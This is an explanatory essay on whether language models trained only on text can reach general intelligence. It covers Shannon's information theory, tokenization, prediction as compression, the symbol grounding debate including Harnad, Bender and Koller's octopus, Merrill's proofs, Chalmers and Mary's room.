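# Whether learning from text can replace learning from images, sound and experience

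## The claim that the kind of data does not matter

A large language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. Some early models, among them GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, learned from text alone. They could still translate, do simple arithmetic and describe objects they could not see. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn this way. Some hold that the kind of data hardly matters, because text, photographs and recordings can all be converted to digits and all contain information about the same world. Others hold that understanding needs perception, action or felt experience, and that more text will not replace them.

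A modality is a kind of data defined by how people record or sense it, such as text, images, sound, video or touch. A text-only model is a language model trained only on text, while a multimodal model is trained on more than one modality. The dispute is whether text-only training could lead to strong AI, meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work. (The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a suitable program has a mind.) Many participants instead say artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called AGI "an ambiguous term" in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and said that an average undergraduate would qualify as AGI.

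### Information without meaning

The claim starts from information theory. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) described a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, and measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. When the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit. A switch with two stable positions stores one bit, and N switches store N bits because together they have 2^N states. A teletype machine with 32 symbols sends at most five bits per symbol, since 2^5 = 32.

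Some symbols are more common than others in real sources, and a good code gives the common ones shorter codes, as Morse code does by giving the letter E a single dot. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome when the coder knows the probabilities. It is given by H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. One of Shannon's examples is a toy source that emits five letters. If all five are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits per letter. If their probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, it drops to about 2.12.

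Shannon meant his theory to cover much more than text. His list of messages includes sound varying over time and the light falling on a television tube. He noted that speech or television becomes a string of discrete symbols, like written English or Chinese, once it is quantized (each continuous value is rounded to one of a fixed set of levels).

Shannon also deliberately left meaning out of his theory. Messages usually refer to things in the world, but he called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In his introduction to the book edition, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), the mathematician Warren Weaver explained that a message full of meaning and a string of pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount of information. He placed the accurate transmission of symbols at the lowest of three levels, below whether the symbols convey the intended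 meaning. Weaver added that the engineering might still turn out to bear on meaning, but a count of bits cannot by itself show that a learner will get anything useful out of them.

### How a sentence, a picture and a sound become integers

An encoding is a rule that turns any kind of data into a sequence of symbols, and ultimately into bits. Suppose a developer has the sentence "The dog barks", a photograph of that dog, and a recording of its bark.

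The developer turns the sentence into numbers by looking up each word or piece of a word in a list of 50,000 entries numbered from 0 to 49,999. The developer cuts the photograph into small squares and replaces each with the number of the closest match in a codebook of 8,192 visual patterns. For the recording, the developer measures the sound wave thousands of times a second and rounds each measurement to one of 256 levels. The picture codes start at 50,000 and the sound levels at 58,192, so the three sets of numbers do not overlap. The integers below are invented.

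| Record | Piece by piece | Number in its own list | Number in the shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The / dog / barks | 17, 402, 9950 | 17, 402, 9950 |
| Photograph | four neighbouring squares | 1310, 1310, 77, 4052 | 51310, 51310, 50077, 54052 |
| Recording | four successive measurements | 128, 131, 140, 133 | 58320, 58323, 58332, 58325 |

Each integer is a token, the unit that a model takes in and predicts. The shared list has 58,448 entries. The network has a separate row of adjustable numbers for each entry, and 51310 enters the computation in the same way as 402. No label marks 51310 as a piece of a picture, so the network can learn this only from the tokens that tend to surround it.

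The three encodings lose different information. Rounding removes faint detail from the sound, and the codebook removes fine texture from the picture. The text encoding keeps the whole sentence, but the writer had already left out the dog's colour, its size and the pitch of its bark.

### How a model learns from them

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares training to autocomplete. The network takes in text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the network slightly so that it would give the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. In the talk *Intuitions on language models* (2024), Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated this with the line "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to" followed by a blank. The model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, from "aardvark" to "zucchini",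 and should give most of it to words such as "drink" and "study".

The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If "study" comes next and the model gave it one chance in eight, the penalty is three bits; at one chance in two it is one bit. The average penalty per token is the cross-entropy loss, and training lowers it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, set out why this is also a measure of compression. A technique known as arithmetic coding can turn any model's predictions into a code, and the expected length of that code in bits is the model's total loss. (Strictly, the bits that store the model itself count too, but over enough data they become negligible.)

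In Shannon's example, a source uses five letters, some more often than others. A model that treats the letters as equally likely has an average loss of 2.32 bits per letter. As it learns the true frequencies, its loss falls towards 2.12 bits, the entropy of the source, which is the lowest average any model can reach. The lowest possible loss for English is unknown, because nobody knows all the patterns in the language.

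Nothing in the formula mentions words. The same procedure would run unchanged on the integers from the photograph or the bark.

### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the case for text runs as follows.

1. The world causes regularities in every record of it. Dogs bark, so both recordings and sentences about dogs contain barking.
2. Anyone can encode any record as bits, to whatever precision they choose.
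3. A good enough predictor of the encoded record must model whatever caused the regularities.
4. So a good enough predictor of text must model the world, and text may suffice for strong AI.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) gives a technical reason to accept it. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities together gives its probability for the entire text, so the essay argues that the objective requires a model to preserve all the information useful for prediction and offers no way to cheat. This describes a perfect score, and the essay acknowledges that a real model can still memorise passages and rely on surface correlations on the way to one.

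*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) objects that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at the facts. If a false statement is the likely continuation, a good predictor predicts the false statement. The paper allows that prediction and accuracy improve together at first, but expects later gains in prediction to come from modelling people's errors more finely. This is a good reason not to assume that a model's output is true, but a weaker argument that the model lacks the facts, since predicting exactly where a writer will go wrong may well require knowing the right answer. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, made much the same observation and concluded that prompting a model tends to underestimate what it can do, because much of its task is working out which mistakes the current writer would make.

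Step 3 also has some empirical support. Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They compared these figures with the models' average scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was about −0.95, meaning that models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. The models are now old, and a correlation does not show which causes the other. The benchmarks were also text, so a model could do well on all of them and still lack whatever it would have learned from pictures.

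Step 4 asks for more than step 3 delivers. The immediate cause of a sentence is a person who decided to write it, and the world shows up in the sentence only as far as it influenced that person. Imagine two worlds that differ in some respect which never leads anyone to write anything different. They produce identical libraries, and no predictor, however good, could tell them apart. The argument therefore needs a further premise about quantity, namely that enough of what matters for general intelligence does leave its mark on text. (A separate objection holds that symbols cannot refer to anything for a system that has never had contact with the world.)

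### Three readings

People who say that the kind of data does not matter may mean any of three things:

- **(a)** Any data can take the form of bits.
- **(b)** One learning method works on any encoded data.
- **(c)** Text contains enough of the world's structure for general intelligence.

Reading (a) is trivially true, and Shannon made the point in 1948, but it does not imply (b). If an encyclopedia is encrypted with a modern cipher, anyone with the key can recover every word from the resulting bits. Without the key, no known method can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance in any reasonable time, so a learner gets nothing from the bits even though they contain all the information.

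The essayist Gwern had a similar worry about the whole argument. In a passage that nost quotes, he wrote that it had always felt "too much like a magic trick", in which someone states some information theory, rewrites every task as sequence prediction, and intelligence appears. He pointed out that plenty of algorithms can solve any problem in theory, given a computer larger than the universe. GPT-3 changed his mind. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he marvelled at what the model could do after training on "a single impoverished modality", and noted that the same simple architecture also produced competitive results on images.

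That is evidence for only a limited version of (b), because the encoding still matters a good deal. An early OpenAI system, Image GPT, used one token per pixel, each standing for one of 512 colours. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E instead represented a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 1,024 tokens from a codebook like the one in the example above, so each token covered a patch of about eight by eight pixels. People had to find an encoding from which the network could learn the structure of images. It seems safer to say that one method works on many naturally occurring kinds of data, once people have encoded them sensibly.

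Nor does (b) imply (c). The most general learner imaginable, trained on a century of rainfall readings from one town, may forecast rain very well, but it will not learn French, because the readings contain no French. A universal method makes text usable, but whether text contains enough information depends on the text. The reverse doesn't hold either, since text might be enough even if the same method failed completely on video.

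Reading (c) also leaves open how much computation would be needed. nost set out the enthusiast's case in four steps: loss keeps falling as developers add computing power and data; it may fall all the way to the entropy of text; a model that had captured every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, because the data includes textbooks on advanced mathematics and debates between leading economists; and the gains arrive fast enough to matter. nost accepted the first three steps but doubted the last, because the abilities people care about might emerge only when loss is just above the entropy, and reaching that point would take an absurd amount of computation. nost's own forecast, that larger models would mostly make existing strengths more reliable, has held up poorly. But GPT-4 could already take in images as well as text, so we can't tell from its successors what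 text alone would have achieved.

### Who has made the claim

DALL-E prompted one of the blunter early statements of (c). *5th January 2021* (Willison, 2021), a blog entry from the day of the announcement, quoted OpenAI's description of the system as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on pairs of texts and images. In a LessWrong thread about DALL-E, started by Daniel Kokotajlo and still listed on the forum's *DALL-E* index page, one participant asked how close OpenAI would get to AGI by training on every sort of media at once. Another doubted that other media would do much for AGI at all. This commenter argued that text contains more than enough to capture intelligent thought because relations and structure matter most, and cited the existence of capable deafblind people as evidence.

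A third answered that high-quality text might run out, that deafblind people still have touch, smell and a sense of their own movement, and that a system trained only on text could hardly paint a picture or sing. The reply conceded the point about painting and added that developers would want multimodal training anyway, to round out a system's abilities. That concession makes (c) easier to defend, because it limits the claim to the source of general intelligence and excludes particular skills such as drawing.

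Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, took a more moderate line in a letter of early 2023, *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*. He recalled that much of the field had regarded text as a very limited source for general intelligence, because animals evolved intelligence without language. He thought the volume of text had partly made up for its limits. A child might hear 100 million words by the age of ten, and someone reading day and night would get through about 130 million a year, whereas GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion. Such a reader would need more than 3,800 years to read that much. A model that has never seen a sunrise has therefore read enough about sunrises to describe one persuasively. Ng still called the world as seen through text "impoverished", and he predicted further progress from text without claiming that it would be enough for general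 intelligence.

Sutskever came closest to stating the whole argument. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, that a network trained to predict the next word learns a representation of the process that produced the text. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him calling the text "a projection of the world". He told Patel, in almost the same words as step 3, that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

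A projection leaves out some information, though. Shadows of a solid object cast from enough angles can pin down its outline, but they cannot show its colour. Sutskever did not treat text as complete either. He told Huang that some things are slow to learn from text and quicker to learn from images, and he described the relation between the two as an exchange rate. When Patel asked whether developers needed other modalities to get more tokens, Sutskever said that they could still go very far with text only, and that going multimodal looked very fruitful.

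Sutskever's emphasis had changed by late 2025, when he said in a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, the problem may be the learning method, and adding images to the training data would not necessarily fix it.

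## Whether words can mean anything without contact with the world

A text-only model learns the word "dog" only from other text, without seeing, hearing or touching a dog. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that such a model's words are not about anything, even if text contains a great deal of information about the world, because nothing connects the words to the things they name. They call this connection between symbols and what they stand for "grounding", and it usually comes through perception, action or causal history.

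### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the objection in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about the AI of the time, mostly programs that combined tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret those tokens as standing for things, but Harnad argued that the interpretation is then in the people's heads, as the meaning of a printed book is in its readers' heads.

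Harnad's example is a person who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds another string, looks that up too, and so on forever. Harnad thought that someone who already speaks another language might just manage it. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts, using their first language and their knowledge of the world. But he thought it was impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and that a purely symbolic machine was in that position.

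Harnad proposed building meaning up from the senses. Someone who looks at horses forms sensory copies of their shapes, which are enough to tell one horse from another. With practice, the person learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. They can then learn new words from descriptions alone. A person who knows horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will recognise the first zebra they see. Harnad therefore required only some words to have a sensory basis, and the dispute about language models is over whether a machine could do without any.

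Harnad's argument does not automatically apply to language models. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and suggested using them to learn the sensory features. A text-only model is a neural network, but it takes in only arbitrary tokens, so it falls between his two categories.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the objection up to date in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They took meaning to be the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. A system that sees only the language, they argued, has no way to learn the relation. Their thought experiment runs like this:

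1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable.
2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. While the two exchange small talk, A suspects nothing.
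4. A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks how B's own catapult turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. It can only offer the sort of vague praise that B has sent before.
5. A bear attacks. A has a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Nothing in the old messages resembles this, and the octopus is no help.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test because it "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world" (quoted in Chalmers, 2023, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*).

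### How the predictions turned out

This was a claim about performance as well as inner meaning, so later models' results can count against it. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text model, and got useless replies. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no model trained purely on language could do the sum. They were wrong about arithmetic, because GPT-3, trained with the same objective on far more text, could do such sums in 2020, the year their paper appeared.

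Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This is weaker evidence, because the web is full of advice about bears and developers now also train most chatbots on images and human ratings. The octopus had only the messages of two islanders, so it might well have failed where a model trained on a large part of the web succeeds. But that failure would be at least partly due to the narrow range of text it had seen, which is a different objection from saying that no amount of text could be enough.

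In Turing's broader test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, cite a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which language models passed, and they conclude that predicting language does not require grounding. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that the test was not sensitive enough. But a defender can say that about any test a model passes, and Bender and Koller's prediction rules out less each time.

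Harnad still holds the objection but no longer expects text-trained models to fail. In *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), he maintains that ChatGPT does not understand, but adds that nobody understands how it can do what it does. He separates a test of verbal ability from a harder test that adds everything a person can do with a body. For the verbal test he relies on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which Searle answers Chinese messages by following a program's instructions by hand, without knowing any Chinese. Searle could not take the place of a robot in the same way, because seeing and moving involve more than following instructions. Harnad suspects that language models do so well because they benefit from the grounding that human writers got through their senses. He may be right, but this version of the objection no longer implies that a text-trained model will fail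 at any task that consists of reading and writing.

### What statements of equality can teach

Bender and Koller also considered a model that reads computer programs and has to work out what they do. They thought this difficult and perhaps impossible, since source code does not include instructions for interpreting it. But programmers also write tests. A test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Because programmers usually write assertions they expect to be true, a model can learn from such a test what setting a variable does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a model could learn from such clues.

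Merrill and colleagues define an assertion mathematically as a statement of whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A rough English counterpart is "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which is true when both descriptions pick out the same animal. Their imaginary learner can query any pair of expressions in any context. This gives it an advantage over a real model, which gets only the equalities that people happened to write down. The learner succeeds if it can give every expression an internal code and then use the codes and the context to determine whether two expressions have the same value.

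Whether a system can learn meaning from text alone depends on a property of the language called strong transparency. In a strongly transparent language, every expression has the same value wherever it appears. Plain arithmetic qualifies because 2+2 is always 4. Programming languages with variables don't, because x+6 is 8 when x is 2 and 9 when x is 3.

Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can always succeed when the language is strongly transparent. Suppose the language contains only whole numbers and the plus sign. The learner lists every possible string in a fixed order that begins 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. To find a code for 2+2, it asks whether 2+2 equals each string in turn until the answer is yes, which happens at 4, and records position 4. For 1+3 it also stops at position 4, and for 2+3 at position 5. From these codes it knows that 2+2 equals 1+3 but not 2+3, and strong transparency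 guarantees that this holds inside any longer sum. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression it started with.

The learner judges every equality correctly without knowing what four objects look like. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating meaning, and they accept that if meaning requires picking out objects in the world, a system without grounding has no direct access to it.

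The impossibility proof uses short programs with a secret number M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program displays an ordinary number n and prints whether n is less than M. The learner needs codes that show, for every n, whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "True".

Suppose the learner queries 1, 10 and 1,000, receives the answer each time that the two match, and then stops, as it eventually must. It would receive the same answers whether M is infinite, in which case the two match for every n, or 1,001, in which case they don't match at n = 1,001. Because the same answers lead to the same codes, the learner must be wrong in one of the two cases. Querying larger numbers doesn't help, because M could still be one more than the largest number queried.

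The proof is sound, but it weakens the case for learning from text less than it seems to, because it requires the learner to be right for every n, with no upper limit. If n can never exceed a million, the learner can halve the range with each question and find M in about twenty. Contact with the world would not help much either. Someone who could run the programs would see them print the same trues and falses, and would face the same problem unless they could look up M itself. The learner fails because it has only a finite amount of evidence, which is also true of people who can see and touch things.

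English is not strongly transparent. "She" and "that" refer to different things in different sentences, sometimes because of facts outside the text, and speakers have only partial knowledge of the world. Merrill and colleagues expect such complications to make meaning harder to learn, though they say they have proved nothing about natural languages. But a reader can usually work out who "she" is from the surrounding sentences, and a model that does so most of the time may be useful even though it falls far short of their standard.

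*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea on neural networks. The researchers trained models built like GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two early language models, only on expressions in an artificial logic language. When the language was strongly transparent, the models could consistently evaluate the expressions and compare their values. When the researchers removed that property and kept the rest the same, performance fell substantially. They reported a parallel difficulty with natural language. Transparency therefore matters to learners of this kind, but these models were small by today's standards, and more data or a larger network might reduce the drop.

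### Meaning from roles and from other speakers

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts, so meaning doesn't have to start with reference. For example, people know that calling something a unicorn implies that it has one horn and looks like a horse, even though the word refers to nothing. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise the consequence for AI: if meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to each other, a model trained on text can capture important parts of it.

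But one pattern of roles can fit more than one set of things. All the arithmetic learner's equalities stay true if each numeral stands for that many pairs of shoes instead of that many single shoes. A richer language would rule this out, for instance with the sentence "a pair is two shoes". The whole of English rules out far more interpretations, but it is hard to say whether it leaves only one. Piantadosi and Hill can accept some ambiguity, because they offer roles as an alternative to reference. According to Xie and Alanwar, Anders Søgaard goes further and thinks that a model can probably learn reference itself from raw text, because the patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages and kinds of data.

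Another reply is that a speaker's words can refer to things because of how other people use those words. The philosopher Saul Kripke described how someone gives a thing a name and a chain of speakers then passes the name on. Another philosopher, Hilary Putnam, pointed out that a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because others in the community can tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to AI in their 2023 paper *Do Language Models Refer?* People who dealt with Obama wrote his name, others copied it, and a model learned from the resulting text. This may be enough for the model's "Obama" to refer to him too.

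Chalmers takes a similar view and illustrates it with Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. In his example, two physically identical language users, one on each planet, receive only text. When they write "water", the one here refers to H2O and its twin refers to XYZ, because those are the substances the people around them were writing about.

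History would settle the question about the shoes, since the people who wrote the numerals were counting one or the other. But on Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and the two sides disagree about whether a model has anything like an intention. Inheriting a word's reference also doesn't give a speaker any new ability. The person in Putnam's example can talk about elms but still cannot find one in a wood. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, which I think is plausible for ordinary names, inherited reference would not help a model with a task.

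Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restate Harnad's problem for neural networks, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, where older programs used discrete symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* they complain that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations. A text-only model has some of them and lacks others:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Does a text-only model have it? |
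|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | In dispute |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and the perceptions and movements that go with it | No |
| Relational | A word and other words | Yes, in great detail |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they have established so far | Partly, when it converses |
| Epistemic | A statement and a store of facts | Yes, if developers attach such a store |

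Mollo and Millière think the real problem is the referential one, and they argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it. A robot's camera also produces lists of numbers, and something still has to make those numbers about a mug rather than about the light hitting the sensor. They draw on theories that explain what a mental state is about by its causes and function. On their account, a vector is about mugs if it carries information about mugs and the system has kept it because that information led to success. They think models fine-tuned on human ratings are good candidates for having such vectors, since people reward answers partly for being right about the world.

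The condition about why a system kept a mechanism is hard to check. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, separate it from the question of whether the mechanism helps the system get things right now. They audited a toy agent that moves around a grid, which interpreted single symbols such as WEST accurately but failed on a combination they had held back. They also ran a pilot on pretrained word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism contributed to present performance, but they could not certify that training had retained it for that reason. Since this history is unclear even for a simple grid agent, nobody should be confident about it for a chatbot.

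Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks the objection is premature. Xie and Alanwar report her view that researchers should characterise what the models represent before deciding whether symbols or grounding are missing. In some of her own work of this kind, which Chalmers describes, she and her colleagues found that models trained on text about colours or directions arrange them internally in nearly the same way as models trained on both text and images. Her advice is good for anyone who thinks that meaning depends on roles, because researchers can find roles by looking inside a model. It won't help with Twin Earth, where two models are identical inside but refer to different liquids.

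### Thinkers that have never sensed anything

Chalmers disputes the premise behind most of these arguments, that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He imagines a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery. At first it thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man floating in the air, cut off from every sensation but still aware that he exists. Chalmers admits that the floating man is an imperfect example, because he has eyes and limbs but isn't using them.

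Chalmers argues that a pure thinker is conceivable, and that whatever is conceivable is possible unless something specific rules it out. He then considers the likely obstacles, including the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory representations. He finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he thinks current psychology supports the view that people have both sensory and non-sensory concepts. He responds similarly to theories that tie all thought to the body, to action or to the surrounding environment, which he finds plausible for some thoughts but doubtful as accounts of all thought.

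He grants that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or "walking" and "dancing". It could know space as a mathematical structure, but perhaps not as people perceive it. It could not think "this" or "that" about an object in front of it. It would also lack the concepts of water and Barack Obama, and could think of them only through descriptions. Adding language would remove many of these limits. A pure thinker that can read might learn that Obama became president in 2009 and comes from Hawaii, and so begin to think about Obama himself. Its grasp of colour words would still be partial, like that of Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen any.

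All this shows at most that thought without senses could exist, and leaves open whether training could produce it. Avicenna's man comes into being fully formed, whereas a language model has to learn everything it knows, and Chalmers thinks that a human born without any working sense would very probably never come to think. He also says that he has not argued that language models do think, though his argument removes one reason for saying that they can't.

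Chalmers defended this position in a public debate on 24 March 2023, announced as *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* by New York University's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan joined him on the "no" side. On the "yes" side were Yann LeCun, who then worked at the university and at Meta, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning. Lake had argued with the psychologist Gregory Murphy that word meaning needs a basis in perception and action. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, they accept that text models come close to human judgements of which words are similar, and deny that the models capture the perceptions, goals and beliefs that people attach to words. Browning and LeCun had written that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words". (LeCun also has a separate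 argument, from the amount of data that the senses deliver.)

Chalmers's slides, *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* (2023), end with four answers. He says that models do not need sensory grounding for thinking and understanding in general, but do need it for some kinds. He also says that they can perform well enough on cognitive tasks without it, and in his published address he cites GPT-4, whose versions with and without images scored about the same on standardised exams. Asked whether current models understand, he answered "mu", a Zen term for declining the question, because a system might behave as if it understood without experiencing anything, and what remains of the question could be only a matter of word choice.

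That puts him closer to Lake than the yes-or-no format suggests. Both think that a model trained on text alone has an incomplete grasp of words like "red". They disagree about how much other thinking depends on such words, and we can't settle that with a thought experiment.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding, but that grounding does not need embodiment. They define grounding as a consistent causal link between symbols and something outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They define intelligence by four abilities and ask what each requires.

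Language models have shown that a system can predict a signal without grounding. Motivation requires grounding, because a system that only predicts has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another, so the preference has to come from outside. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes as a result. Learning from experience requires feedback about which results were good. None of the four requires a physical body. For example, programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error in environments that consist entirely of rules.

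Their own example is a language model that runs on a server, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. A cooperative person asks it to earn a certain sum by a deadline. The model looks for paid work such as fixing code, tries several kinds, compares what they bring in and does more of what pays. The person carries out only the steps it requests, such as transferring money.

The answer depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan accept that a system without a body may lack physical intuition, as critics say, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require it. Strong AI would need some physical intuition, since people reason about furniture and traffic every day. Ma and Narayanan also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build.

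Their argument is more useful for distinguishing models that only predict text from models that can also act and observe the results. A model that has only predicted a fixed library of text has processed descriptions of consequences without causing any. If the same model is given a command line, it can delete a file, request the file again and receive an error message. It has then acted on something outside itself and observed the result, entirely through text.

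## Whether experience carries information that no description can

Even if a text-only model's word "red" refers to red because the people who wrote its training data could see, someone can still object that the model is missing something, because people learn some things only by having an experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* traces this idea back at least to John Locke. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with perfect powers of reasoning who knows every physical truth about ammonia. Broad thought the archangel would still not know what ammonia smells like.

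Philosophers use the term "phenomenal experience" for what it is like to see, hear or feel something, and "qualia" for the particular qualities of that experience, such as the smell of ammonia. If Broad was right, no amount of text could teach qualia.

### Fred and Mary

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He began by imagining a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. After someone shuffles the tomatoes out of his sight, he sorts them into the same two groups again. Fred explains that the groups are two colours, as different to him as yellow and blue are to everyone else. Physiologists find that his eyes separate two bands of wavelengths within the red part of the spectrum. Jackson argued that they could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour looks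 like. He reasoned that if surgeons could give everyone eyes like Fred's, people would expect to find out, so they cannot have known already.

Jackson made the same point with an ordinary colour by imagining Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about how people see, down to how light from the sky leads someone to say "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something if she left the room or got a colour television.

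His target was physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. The argument goes like this:

1. In the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something.
3. What she learns is a fact, and she could not have worked it out from the facts she already had.
4. If physicalism is true, someone who knows all the physical facts can work out all the others.
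5. So physicalism is false.

Mary's lessons were all descriptions, so if she learns a new fact when she leaves, there is a fact that no library contains, whether or not the argument's conclusion is true. Some physicalists accept that there is such a fact but reject the fourth premise. They point out that water is H2O, although nobody could discover this by reasoning alone, and they think experiences might be physical in the same way. Jackson replied that a full enough physical story, including which substance fills the lakes, would let a person work out the facts about water.

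Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything. Suppose someone tries to trick her on her release with a blue banana. She could scan her own brain, see that it is in the state that blue things produce in other people's brains, and recognise the trick. Dennett thought people underestimate what complete physical knowledge would allow. But the example only shows that Mary could name the colour correctly. Most people's intuition is that she would still be surprised by how it looks.

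### Lessons and abilities

The philosopher David Lewis agreed that lessons could not teach Mary what red is like, but he denied that she was missing a fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988), he first set out what Jackson's side has to believe, which he called the hypothesis of phenomenal information. For Lewis, gaining information means ruling out possibilities. Someone who hears that it is raining in Chicago can rule out every possibility in which Chicago is dry. If seeing red gives Mary information, there must be possibilities that are physically identical and differ only in what red is like, and the experience must rule some of them out.

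Lewis then argued that teaching Mary non-physical facts would not help either. Suppose physicalism is false, and scientists discover a non-physical part of the mind and work out its laws. Mary could attend lectures on those laws in her room, and she still wouldn't know what red is like. Phenomenal information would therefore have to be something that no lesson on any subject could convey, and Lewis thought it more reasonable to conclude that there is no such thing.

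Lewis proposed that Mary gains the abilities to recognise, imagine and remember the experience of red. He credited this idea, known as the ability hypothesis, to Laurence Nemirow, who had set it out in a 1979 dissertation. In an earlier *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis used the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can imagine Vegemite ice cream and so predict whether they would eat a second helping. Nobody expects a lecture to teach that ability, just as nobody expects a lecture on balance to teach people to ride a bicycle.

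Lewis also described a machine that combines two devices. One is a data bank that stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine need not be able to make a template from a description in its data bank. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability, not information, or at most it lacks the information in a usable form. Lewis thought that people might be rather like this machine.

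A text-only model resembles the data bank, but a machine could have the faculty that Lewis left out. A programmer who knows which wavelengths red things reflect can write a detector for red without showing it anything red. Lewis allowed that artificial traces of an experience would serve as well as the experience. No one can write such traces into a person's brain from a textbook, but developers can change any number in a neural network, and could write the traces there if they knew which numbers to change. On the ability hypothesis, then, Mary's problem may come from how human brains are built and need not apply to every learner.

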